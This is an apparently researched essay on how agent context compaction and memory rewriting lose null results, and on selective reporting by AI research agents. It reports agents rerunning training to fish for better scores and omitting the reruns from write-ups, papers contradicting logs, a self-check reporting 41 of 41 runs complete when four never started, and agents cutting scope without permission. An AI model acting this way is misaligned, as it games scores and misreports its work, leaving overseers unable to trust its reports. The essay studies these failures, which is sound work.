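Anthropic offers several kinds of compaction to developers who build agents on its Claude models. Anthropic's *Compaction*, documentation from May 2026, describes one that runs on the company's servers:

1. The software starts compaction when the session passes a threshold, by default 150,000 tokens.
2. The model writes a summary of the session so far.
3. The software stores the summary in a marked block, and the model carries on from there.
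4. On later requests, the software drops everything before that block.

The default prompt covers "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It does not mention failed attempts or checks that found nothing, though a model could count either as a learning. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* suggests that developers replace the prompt when the default summary "drops something a later turn needs", but they may not notice the omission until the agent has made a mistake.

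Anthropic's *Context editing* documents a more specific prompt, used for summarisation that runs in the developer's own program and starts at 100,000 tokens. The prompt has headings for the task, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and other context to preserve. The discoveries heading includes approaches that "didn't work (and why)". In the document's example, a summary of two or three thousand tokens replaces nearly 100,000. It records that the agent analysed 52 files and found three outdated software components. The total is useful, but the summary omits what else the agent looked for in those files and didn't find.

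The sample prompt in *Session memory compaction* (Shamon, 2026) includes an instruction to record "Approaches that failed (so they aren't retried)". Shamon also ranks what to preserve if space runs short: user corrections first, then errors, then active work, and completed work last. A passed check is completed work, so it would be among the first things dropped.

A failed approach is also different from a check that found nothing. An agent that inspects five files for a fault and finds none has not failed. None of these three prompts explicitly lists such results among the things to include, and neither does the built-in prompt of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which lists progress, key decisions, constraints, remaining work and critical data.

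Compaction can also affect safety tests. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for evaluating AI models, has an option that summarises a session under headings like those in *Context editing*, by default once the session fills 90% of the context window.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automatically compacts a session as it nears the limit. Users can tell it what to focus on instead of accepting what, in Anthropic's words, "the automatic pass guesses is important". After writing the summary, the program reloads up to five of the most recently modified files that the agent has read or edited. This favours files that the agent changed over files that it only read.

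The original text often still exists after a session is summarized. Claude Code keeps a transcript on the user's computer and adds the summary to it. When compaction runs on Anthropic's servers, the developer's program can keep the earlier messages. The compaction method in *Context editing* replaces the whole message history, so the developer has to save a separate copy.

*Context Compaction Deep Dive* (2026), an independent blog post, reports that Codex can receive an encrypted summary that only OpenAI's servers can read. The encryption prevents users from tampering with the summary, but also from checking which findings it kept.

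### A debugging session, before and after

In a hypothetical example, an agent has to find out why an online shop sometimes charges customers twice. It tests three possible causes: payments resent after a time-out, two copies of the payment program running at once, and duplicate orders in the database. None is responsible. The session is then compacted twice.

| Stage | What the agent can see about the search |
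|---|---|
| Full trace | Three tests, with their commands, settings and outputs |
| First summary | "Tested resent payments, overlapping programs and duplicate orders. None was responsible." |
| Second summary | "Cause of double charges not yet found." |

The second summary is true, and it fits Anthropic's description of Claude Code's summaries, which keep "unresolved bugs" and discard "redundant tool outputs or messages". The bug is unresolved, and the output of three clean tests can easily look redundant.

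When the agent resumes, re-sent payments are still the most obvious explanation, so it tests them again. Suppose the agent began with the probabilities in the first column below, and each test had a 90% chance of detecting the cause it checked for if that cause was responsible.

| Possible cause | Before the tests | After three clean tests | With only the second summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resent payments | 40% | 14% | 40% |
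| Overlapping programs | 25% | 9% | 25% |
| Duplicate orders | 15% | 5% | 15% |
| Something else | 20% | 71% | 20% |

Given the three null results, the agent should look for a new explanation. Without a record of them, it goes back to its first guess. Repeating the test could reveal a fault that the first test missed, but it is a poor use of time when the cause is probably something else.

The first summary also has a weakness, because a null result applies only to the conditions of the test, as with the training experiments Prime Intellect studied. After reading "None was responsible", the agent might never return to a cause it had tested only when the shop was quiet. A line such as "Resent payments: 200 simulated time-outs, one customer at a time, no double charge" takes about 20 tokens and would guard against both mistakes.

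### What repeated rewriting does to memory

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a sudden loss of memory in a test of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which a model maintains a store of advice by rewriting all of it at each step. On the AppWorld benchmark, the store had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the store to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no stored advice.

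The team calls this context collapse. This single case shows that a rewrite can erase most of a memory, but not how often that happens.

The proposed remedy, ACE, keeps each piece of advice as a separate item. A model proposes new items and ordinary code merges them into the list, so no single rewrite can erase everything. Counters record how often each item helped or did harm. ACE beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks. It also removes near-duplicate items, which suits advice but would be a bad way to count events, because entries for 49 clean checks could look like copies of a single entry.

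Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied slower damage caused by repeated updates. They used ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. GPT-5.4 had solved 19 puzzles without any memory. It then went through them one at a time with the correct solutions available, updating a set of general lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. In the abstract, 54% is the share of puzzles the model failed, but in the results section it is the share the model still solved.

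When GPT-5.4 wrote its lessons from all 19 puzzles at once, it kept solving every one, even after 50 rounds. In this case, summarising did harm only when the model did it piece by piece.

Some of the fall from 100% could come from how the team chose the puzzles, because a model that solves a puzzle once may fail it the next time. A larger test with ten complete runs gives a fairer comparison. On 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory, its average accuracy was 58.5% with no memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Results typically varied by about five points between runs, so a 20-point drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

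The researchers also gave four newer models full control over their own memories:

| Model | No memory | Highest score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first and then got worse, though Claude Sonnet 5 still did better than it had without memory. Some decline from a peak is expected, because the highest of several scores is partly luck. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 22-point falls of GLM and DeepSeek.

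The rewritten lessons often lost the detail that had made them useful. Dylan Zhang's project page, *Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs*, shows a lesson that GPT-5-mini wrote about recolouring the largest object in a grid. The first version mentioned "max size". By round 50, this had become "a derived per-object numeric attribute", which is still true but doesn't specify what to measure.

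### Which step does the damage?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues next changed the update process while giving GPT-5.4 the same material in the same order:

| How the model updated its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Added lessons but never changed old ones | 50.0% |
| Added or deleted lessons but never rewrote them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
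| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

According to the paper, rewriting is the most damaging single step. But stopping it gained only 6.8 points, and hiding the old lessons as well gained another 20. This suggests that mistakes in old lessons mislead the model when it writes new ones.

Deleting lessons helped the agent solve puzzles, although the same habit would ruin an estimate of how often something happens.

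In another experiment, an agent could choose whether to keep a raw record, delete it or turn it into a lesson. It kept mostly raw records and was about twice as accurate as an agent that had to write lessons at every step. An agent that could only keep or delete raw records did as well or better.

Raw records outperformed rewritten lessons in some tests but not others. On the household tasks of ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 54% of the time without memory, between 58% and 85% with lessons from ACE and two other methods, and 90% with all its stored attempts in the prompt. But on AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 74% with ACE's lessons and at most 70% with stored attempts.

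### How small losses compound

Even a nearly faithful rewrite can distort a base rate if the model repeats it often enough. Suppose each rewrite keeps 99% of the recorded anomalies and 90% of the clean checks. Starting from 20 anomalies in 1,000 checks, the record would change as follows:

| Number of rewrites | Anomalies left | Clean checks left | Apparent anomaly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 980 | 2% |
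| 10 | 18 | 342 | 5% |
| 20 | 16 | 119 | 12% |
| 50 | 12 | 5 | 71% |

If each rewrite keeps a fraction k1 of anomalies and k0 of clean checks, then after n rewrites the odds of an anomaly in the record are the true odds multiplied by (k1/k0)ⁿ. Here k1/k0 is only 1.1, so a reader who compared one summary with the text before it might see little wrong.

This result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that the keep rates are the same in every rewrite. A model can also discard nearly everything at once, as in the collapse to 122 tokens.

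### Do any of these tests measure lost null results?

The experiments on context collapse and faulty memory measure whether an agent can complete tasks, not which findings remain in its memory. A memory could therefore lose every null result without lowering the score if the tasks did not depend on those results.

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AMA-Bench*, come closer because they ask questions about what happened in an agent's past work. The main part of their benchmark has 2,496 questions about traces from six kinds of task, including software engineering, web browsing and games. Annotators wrote 12 questions for each trace, and a second annotator checked them. The questions test four abilities:

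- recalling events and their order
- working out what an action depended on
- tracking how a situation changed
- condensing the record to its key information

Many memory systems answered questions less accurately than the same model did with the long record in its context window. Zhao and colleagues blame compression that loses information and searches that retrieve text only because it resembles the question. Much of this compression was designed for conversation, which contains a lot of filler. Agents' traces are denser, and a single line of output may determine what the agent can do next.

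The paper's own system, AMA-Agent, stores the causal links between steps and can search the record by keyword. It beat the best existing memory system by 11.16%, but its average accuracy was still only 57.22%.

None of the four abilities is specific to negative findings, although a recall question could be about a test that found nothing. The fourth ability includes "filtering redundant content", which could reward a system for dropping routine results. *Experience Rot* provides more direct evidence of harm, because agents in that study stopped checking their work after researchers cut a successful check from the history.

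Researchers could run a fairly simple, direct test of what survives by planting a known number of faults and clean checks in a session, compacting it, and asking which components had passed. A similar method has been used to look for facts from review documents in a summary. The test would give separate retention rates for faults and clean results, which are needed to correct a filtered record.

### The case for summaries

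Agents still need to shorten their records because of limited context windows and context rot. Zhang, Lin and colleagues agree that agents can't keep adding raw records forever and will eventually need general lessons.

Summaries can also be part of a successful design. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored poorly on a set of puzzle games, tripled its score when OpenAI let it retain its earlier reasoning and turned on compaction. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first. The result shows that an agent can do far better in a set-up that includes compaction than in one that handles its history badly, but it does not show how much compaction contributed, because the gain reflects both settings together.

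The harm from long contexts also varies. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues padded a prompt to about 790,000 tokens, accuracy changed by less than four points. On those puzzles, at least, length alone did much less harm than faulty lessons. Processing that much text at every step still takes a lot of compute.

The best policy therefore depends on the task. Anthropic recommends compaction for work with clear, measurable progress and for tasks that leave files outside the conversation. It considers compaction less suitable for work that requires precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables, and a long search for a bug can easily require both.

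### Keeping the original within reach

An agent can work from a short summary while the software keeps the full record elsewhere. In tool-result clearing, Anthropic's servers remove old results from the model's context, while the developer's program keeps the complete history. By default, clearing starts at 100,000 tokens and keeps the three most recent tool results. Developers can exempt particular tools, so they could keep test results while clearing long web pages. They can also clear the details of each call, but then the context may no longer show which file the agent tested.

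*Inside Claude Code's Compaction System*, an unofficial analysis, describes a related method that saves large tool outputs to disk and leaves a reference to them in the context window. The agent can open the originals when it needs them.

Having an agent save its own notes is a less reliable safeguard. Anthropic's software can warn Claude before clearing context, so that Claude can copy important information to a file. But Claude still has to guess what it will need, just as it does when it writes a summary.

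A selection of raw records is also incomplete. In the puzzle experiments, the store held at most 50 or 100 records, and the agent chose which to delete. Such a store can supply good examples without showing how often attempts failed.

A full log helps only if the agent knows when to consult it. In the debugging example, the results of the three tests could still be on disk, but "cause not yet found" gives the agent no reason to look for them. "Three causes tested and ruled out; see the test log" is almost as short, and an agent that saw it would know to read the results before testing again.

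## Research agents that report their best runs

An agent can keep every result on disk and still leave most of them out of the paper it writes. This is a practical problem with AI scientist systems, in which language models carry out a whole research project, from the idea through the code and experiments to the finished article. These systems can quickly try many versions of a method. If they report only the best result, readers face something like publication bias within a single paper.

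### Choosing by test score

Machine learning researchers guard against this by splitting their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training set, compare versions of it on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to measure how well the chosen version works. If they choose a version by its test set score instead, that score will be too high because it will partly reflect luck.

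Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, checked two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for this mistake. They invented a task so that it could not have been in the language models' training data. Each item is a row of symbols in four possible shapes and four possible colours. A row is labelled "accept" if it meets every condition in a hidden rule, and "reject" otherwise. Possible conditions include exactly three triangles, a red fourth symbol and an even number of squares. The system must develop a model that predicts the label.

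The test of selection had four steps:

1. The systems carried out full research projects on this task and logged every attempt.
2. From each project, the researchers picked five attempts that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores.
3. They made a copy of each set of five with the test scores reversed, so that the best attempt in training and validation now had the worst test score.
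4. They gave both versions to the part of the system that selects which attempt to build on or report.

A system that ignored test scores would choose the same attempts from both versions. The researchers ran 200 trials of each version on each system:

| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, real scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, real scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
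|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the fifth-ranked attempt when the scores were real, but chose it about half the time when that attempt had the best test score. Agent Laboratory showed a smaller shift in the same direction.

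Real attempts seldom have test scores that run exactly opposite to their other scores. The experiment therefore shows what the selection responds to, but does not measure how much the systems inflate results in an ordinary paper. A simple remedy, in principle, is to hide the test scores from the selecting program until it has chosen.

Luo and colleagues also found other kinds of selection. They asked each system to choose four of 20 datasets for its experiments. When the list included the best previous score on each dataset, 47% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18% when the list left those scores out. Agent Laboratory mostly chose the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. The researchers found no evidence that either system picked the metric that made its results look best.

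In another experiment, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest method should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. In five of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and in three of those five it reported a test accuracy of 100%. Some of the resulting papers did not disclose the change of data.

### What an auditor can see in the paper

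Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such problems. They gave it separate instructions for each of four problems. For each problem, it judged 200 projects, half of which had that problem. The researchers had planted some of the rarer problems.

The auditor was right 51% of the time, close to chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

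| Selection by test score | Paper only | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Affected projects that the auditor flagged | 32% | 67% |
| Clean projects that it wrongly flagged | 25% | 27% |
| Overall accuracy | 53.5% | 70% |

With the logs, the auditor caught roughly twice the share of affected projects and raised hardly any more false alarms. This makes sense because the discarded runs appear only in the log, and a paper that reports one run looks much the same whether the agent made one run or 50.

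An auditor this accurate is still unreliable on any single paper. If one project in ten had selected its results by test score, the auditor would flag about 31 out of 100 projects, and only about seven of those 31 would have selected their results that way. It would be more useful for deciding which projects a person should examine.

Most readers can't make this check. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 working systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* and found that 83% released their code but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A reader can learn from the code how a system runs an experiment, but not how many experiments it ran before it wrote the paper.

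### InnovationEval: repeating a run until the score rises

The systems that Luo and colleagues tested had selection built into their software. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published early results from InnovationEval, in which newer agents selected results on their own. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the test. Agents had to invent a post-training technique that beat a strong existing method. Post-training is the stage in which developers improve a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Epoch then compared the agents' gains with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

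The two main models compared were Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to do all the research itself, from forming ideas to analysing results and deciding when to stop.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs when they struggled to make progress. Scores vary by chance between runs, so an agent that repeats a run often enough will eventually get a good score from a useless method. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the test, reports that the agents submitted the best result for each dataset separately.

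Selecting the best run separately for each dataset makes the bias worse. Suppose a useless method's score on each of five datasets varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, independently across datasets. If the agent does ten runs and reports the best score on each dataset, its average over the five is expected to be about 1.5 points too high. If it had to choose a single run for all five, the lucky and unlucky scores would partly cancel, and the best run's average would be expected to be only about 0.7 points too high.

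The agents' transcripts indicate that both recognised that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described some of the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the metrics, while Sol did not mention them at all. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, but they can't tell how much of it was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

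Little was left after Epoch excluded these gains. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of the method, Sol achieved 15% of the gain, apparently by copying earlier methods. The drop from 35% to 15% can't be used to measure selection because it includes a correction for speed.

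If the write-ups had stated the number of runs, readers could have corrected for the selection by giving the older method the same number of attempts and comparing the best scores, or by averaging all the runs. Without that number, readers can't tell the best of ten scores from the score of a single run.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, but neither matched its results. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Since the technique does work, the null results probably came from how the agent implemented or tested it. An agent that recorded them only as "SDPO does not help" would have passed on a false conclusion, much as the weaker models in Prime Intellect's runs blamed ideas for failures caused by their own coding errors.

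Agents with large budgets can select their results, recognise that this is misleading, and say little or nothing about it in the paper. The evidence comes from two models on a single task, so it doesn't establish how common the behaviour is.

### Into the Unknown: papers that don't match the work

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of whether agents' papers are faithful to their experiments. They asked ten scientists, most with ties to US national laboratories, for research directions that followed on from 15 of the scientists' own papers and that nobody had yet published. Nine agents each attempted all 15, for a total of 135 submissions. The agents had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit.

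Submissions had to include a paper, the code and the logs. A judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked each submission four times against a list of conditions the agent had received in advance. One group of conditions concerned integrity; for example, every number in the paper had to trace to an entry in the logs.

Only 21 of the 135 submissions met all the integrity conditions. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol six and Claude Opus 5.5 four, while the other six agents produced none. No submission also met the scientists' conditions for a complete and successful paper. The 114 that failed on integrity often had several problems at once:

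| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper does not match the code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent did not complete | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
| The paper misreports the results of the older method | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

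None of these categories is specifically about leaving out unsuccessful runs, so the 114 failures should not count as 114 cases of selective reporting.

The standard was also strict, because a submission failed if it missed a single condition. If meeting 90% of the conditions had been enough, 31 submissions would have passed, all from the same three agents. The result also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the submissions with Claude Opus 5.5 and a different set-up, twice as many passed.

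In 128 of the 135 submissions, the required files and records were inadequate. The requirements included a plan written before the experiments, the training log for each seed and a record of attempted work. An auditor would need these documents to discover that an agent had dropped a run.

The second finding comes from the logs of one Claude Fable 5 project. The agent planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, and copied the list from the launch program instead of the plan. The check reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A count of runs protects against omission only if it comes from a list made before the runs began.

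Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 submissions and found similarly lenient self-checking in 58 of them. In 21, the agent had reduced the scope of the work without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

To examine whether these failures were fabrication, Alfaqeeh and colleagues traced individual numbers back to the agents' files. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the submissions by hand and sorted them into three groups. A claim was traceable if a file gave that value for the quantity described. It came from the wrong source if the value existed only for another experiment, metric or run. Otherwise it was "not found", which does not prove that the agent invented it, since the agent may have computed the value without saving it.

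About four in five of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong source. For example, one paper reported a model's result as 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but never as that result, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

A program that searches the files for each reported number would have accepted between 87% and 95% of such errors. The team therefore built a stricter checker, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around the same number in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers, and certifies the claim only if the reported number matches better than all of them. People judged 78 of the 85 certified claims to be traceable.

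However, the checker certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the uncertified claims were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in another). Treating an uncertified number as false would therefore usually be wrong.

Misattribution of this kind differs from omission. Suppose an agent trains a model with ten different seeds and gets scores between 70 and 75. If it reports 75 as the model's score on a different dataset, it has misattributed the number. If it reports 75 on the right dataset but leaves out the other nine runs, the number is real and correctly attributed, so the checker could certify the paper even though it gives a false impression of how well the model usually does.

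An auditor can find misattributed numbers by tracing each claim in the paper back to the files, but finding omitted runs requires checking whether each run in the files appears in the paper. The misattribution study did only the first kind of search, so its figure of four in five doesn't measure how many runs the agents left out. The figure also doesn't show whether the misattributed numbers tended to make the agents' methods look better, as they would if the agents had chosen them for their results.

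### Agents that gave up their best claims

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents behaved quite differently. They developed "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper and the researchers who wrote the paper review the result. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a prediction model was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus processors for experiments.

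The researchers read the agents' raw exchanges with the model and all the agents' saved code. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make a result look better. Both agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when experiments contradicted them. In the personas project, the agent abandoned its planned main claim after an early null result, and a later comparison with a rival method overturned the replacement claim. The agent then spent its remaining time on a nine-hour test of a new method, which failed, and it recorded the failure. In the other project, a late result seemed to restore the positive claim, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error.

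This surprised collaborators who knew the field. Before seeing any results, seven of the 11 who answered the question had predicted that the agent would cherry-pick results or adjust the analysis until something looked significant.

Helper agents misreported results five times. The main agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the error each time, and none reached the final papers.

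The negative results were weak evidence, though. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and rejected them quickly. In the data-detection project, the agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then argued that no detector of the kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the small tests. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

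An agent can thus be open about its null results and still mislead readers who take a failed small test as proof that an idea is wrong. Some of the collaborators argued that settling on a negative result so early resembled reward hacking, since the agents had to submit a paper and a negative finding was the easiest to defend. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, wrote that its results seemed to come from "post hoc choices". This doesn't contradict the clean logs, because an agent can choose its experiments badly and still disclose all of them.

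The shadow evaluations covered only two questions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. The same model left its reruns out of its InnovationEval write-up, so selective reporting can't be a fixed trait of the model. InnovationEval gave the agents a score to beat, while the shadow evaluations gave them a question to answer and a reviewer to satisfy. That may explain the difference, but the instructions and the surrounding software also differed, and nobody has changed the goal while keeping those the same.

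### Does a biased literature bias the systems that learn from it?

AI scientist systems also read papers, both in training and when they search for earlier work. If the literature lacks null results, the systems may conclude that hypotheses succeed more often than they do. Chauhan (2026), in *Dead Science Walking*, makes this argument and defines a "null result gap":

Δ = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share that are true or replicate

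For psychology, Chauhan puts the first share at about 92%. The second is 36%, the proportion of 100 published studies whose findings held up when other researchers repeated them. The gap is therefore 0.56. Rougher estimates of the gap for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Unpublished null results, small samples and flexible analyses can all contribute to the gap, as can replications that are themselves wrong.

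Chauhan then argues that an AI system widens the gap in three stages. A search finds supporting papers more easily than null results, a language model turns mixed evidence into a confident summary, and an automated reviewer favors confident and novel claims. The paper assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to about 2.18. With multipliers of only 1.1 each, the product is still 1.33.

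These totals are not evidence of amplification. Chauhan describes the multipliers as first-order estimates rather than measurements of any working system. The definition also requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the model can't represent a stage that corrects the bias, such as a search program that looks for failed replications. The result is also hard to interpret, because multiplying psychology's gap by 2.18 gives 1.22, and a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan accepts this and treats the product as an index.

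The evidence for the separate steps is better. In a 2014 study by Franco and colleagues, which Chauhan cites, researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones, and strong results were 40 points more likely to be published. A 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee found that language models' summaries of scientific papers overgeneralised the findings in 26% to 73% of cases, and were nearly five times as likely as human summaries to do so. These studies did not test whether missing null results and overstated summaries lead a research system to propose worse hypotheses or place too much trust in them.

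Chauhan's main example is ego depletion, the theory that exerting self-control uses up a limited supply of it. Many early studies supported the theory, but a large replication in 2016 found little effect. A system that retrieved only the early studies might propose new treatments based on a discredited idea. The replication was published, so a better search would find it. Null results that nobody wrote up are a harder problem because no search can retrieve them. A system could at most make a general allowance for their absence.

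AI-written papers could worsen the shortage of null results if they enter the literature and later systems learn from them. A paper like those from InnovationEval would add a lucky result without the failed runs behind it. Agents that reported their negative findings, as in the shadow evaluations, would help reduce the shortage, though underpowered tests could add false negatives.

Researchers could test the argument directly with an experiment modeled on the antidepressant trials. They could give a research system either the published articles or the complete trial results and ask how well the drugs work. A system given only the articles would overestimate the benefit if it took them at face value, but would come closer to the truth if it allowed for missing trials. The researchers would have to invent the drugs and trials, because current models have probably read about the real ones.

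## Data-analysis agents tested on data with no effect

Readers can seldom recover the analyses that an agent left out of its paper, but anyone with the same model, instructions and data can rerun the agent and see what it chooses. This isn't possible with a human researcher. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) use reruns to measure how far an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results. They also tested four agents on data in which every true effect was zero, so any significant finding was false.

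These were coding agents, which read files and write and run programs. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,260 social scientists surveyed in February and March 2026 had adopted such agents in their work.

### Why a selected p-value is too small

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect. When a researcher fixes the analysis in advance and no effect exists, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below the 0.05 significance threshold 5% of the time.

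This guarantee fails if the results influence the choice of analysis. Suppose a job programme does nothing, and an analyst tests its effect on six unrelated outcomes and reports the smallest p-value. The chance that at least one of the six falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Each test is sound on its own, but the smallest of six p-values is not a valid p-value. Statisticians call the study of such problems selective inference.

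The analyst needn't intend to mislead anyone. Focusing on teenagers because the programme seemed to help them more than adults creates the same problem.

### Four agents and a programme that did nothing

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an imaginary employment-support programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants across four sites, with half the participants randomly assigned to the programme. The data covered nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and health, after six and twelve months. The simulation gave the programme no effect on any outcome. The documentation specified the basic statistical method but left the agent to choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the control variables.

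Each agent received a prompt for "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". The instructions were to explore the data, compare outcomes and groups, decide which finding to lead with, and discuss the alternatives and the finding's exploratory nature. Each agent analysed each dataset once, and a few runs produced no usable report.

| Model | Usable reports | Reports that led with a significant result |
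|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 97 (98%) |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88 (88%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74 (74%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 52 (54%) |

The errors came from choosing among tests, and the tests themselves worked as they should. In a related simulation, the team ran Luna's saved programs on thousands of new datasets with no effect, and the programs gave a significant result 4.1% to 5.9% of the time.

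Luna did much the same with real data. The team took two published experiments, one on a workplace wellness programme and one on financial information for mothers, and shuffled the record of who had received the treatment. They added a made-up treatment to a third study, a consumer survey. Luna led with a significant result in 99 of 102 datasets.

### How much did the prompt contribute?

The team didn't test a neutral prompt on the same data, so it's unknown how much the word "compelling" contributed. The team also told agents to compare many results and pick one, so the figures of 54% to 98% describe agents searching for a result to feature. An agent that tested one hypothesis fixed in advance should be wrong about 5% of the time.

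Milder requests may also lead agents to select results. In an informal demonstration in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski asked Claude Code only whether a dataset on 100 people contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and led with the strongest significant correlation, which had a p-value of 0.019.

Free Systems' *Things Are Getting Stranger* reports that models refused explicit requests to p-hack (try analyses until one is significant) but complied when the request was presented as legitimate exploration. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told agents to choose, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to a given hypothesis. The estimates hardly changed, but Claude Code's written conclusions switched to supporting the hypothesis. Counting significant p-values, as the zero-effect simulations did, would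 miss this kind of bias.

### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues correct an agent's p-value by measuring how often it makes the same choice on other versions of the data:

1. The agent analyses the full dataset, reports a p-value and saves a program that repeats only the chosen analysis. It also states which model and hypothesis it tested.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples of the data, each containing a tenth of the participants in the simulations.
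3. The saved program runs on every subsample. A subsample counts as favourable if its p-value is at least as small as the original one.
4. The researcher resets the agent and replays it, with the original prompt, on some favourable subsamples and some others.
5. Each replayed agent commits to its own analysis, then judges whether it matches the original.

The replays have to look like ordinary data. Drawing participants with replacement would create duplicates that an agent might notice, so the team drew without replacement. They also updated the sample sizes in the documentation, because agents in early tests had spent time trying to explain why those sizes didn't match the data.

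The selection multiplier, λ, compares two probabilities:

λ = probability of choosing the analysis when its result is at least as favourable as the original / overall probability of choosing it

The corrected p-value is the original p-value multiplied by λ. If the agent chooses the analysis equally often whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same.

Let a₁ be the share of replays on favourable subsamples that choose the original analysis, and a₀ the share on the other subsamples. If there is no effect, a dataset as favourable as the original occurs with probability p. The overall probability of choosing the original analysis is therefore p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀.

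Suppose the original p-value is 0.02, and the agent makes the same choice in 30 of 100 favourable replays and 10 of 100 others:

- Overall probability: 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.104
- Selection multiplier: 0.30 / 0.104 ≈ 2.9
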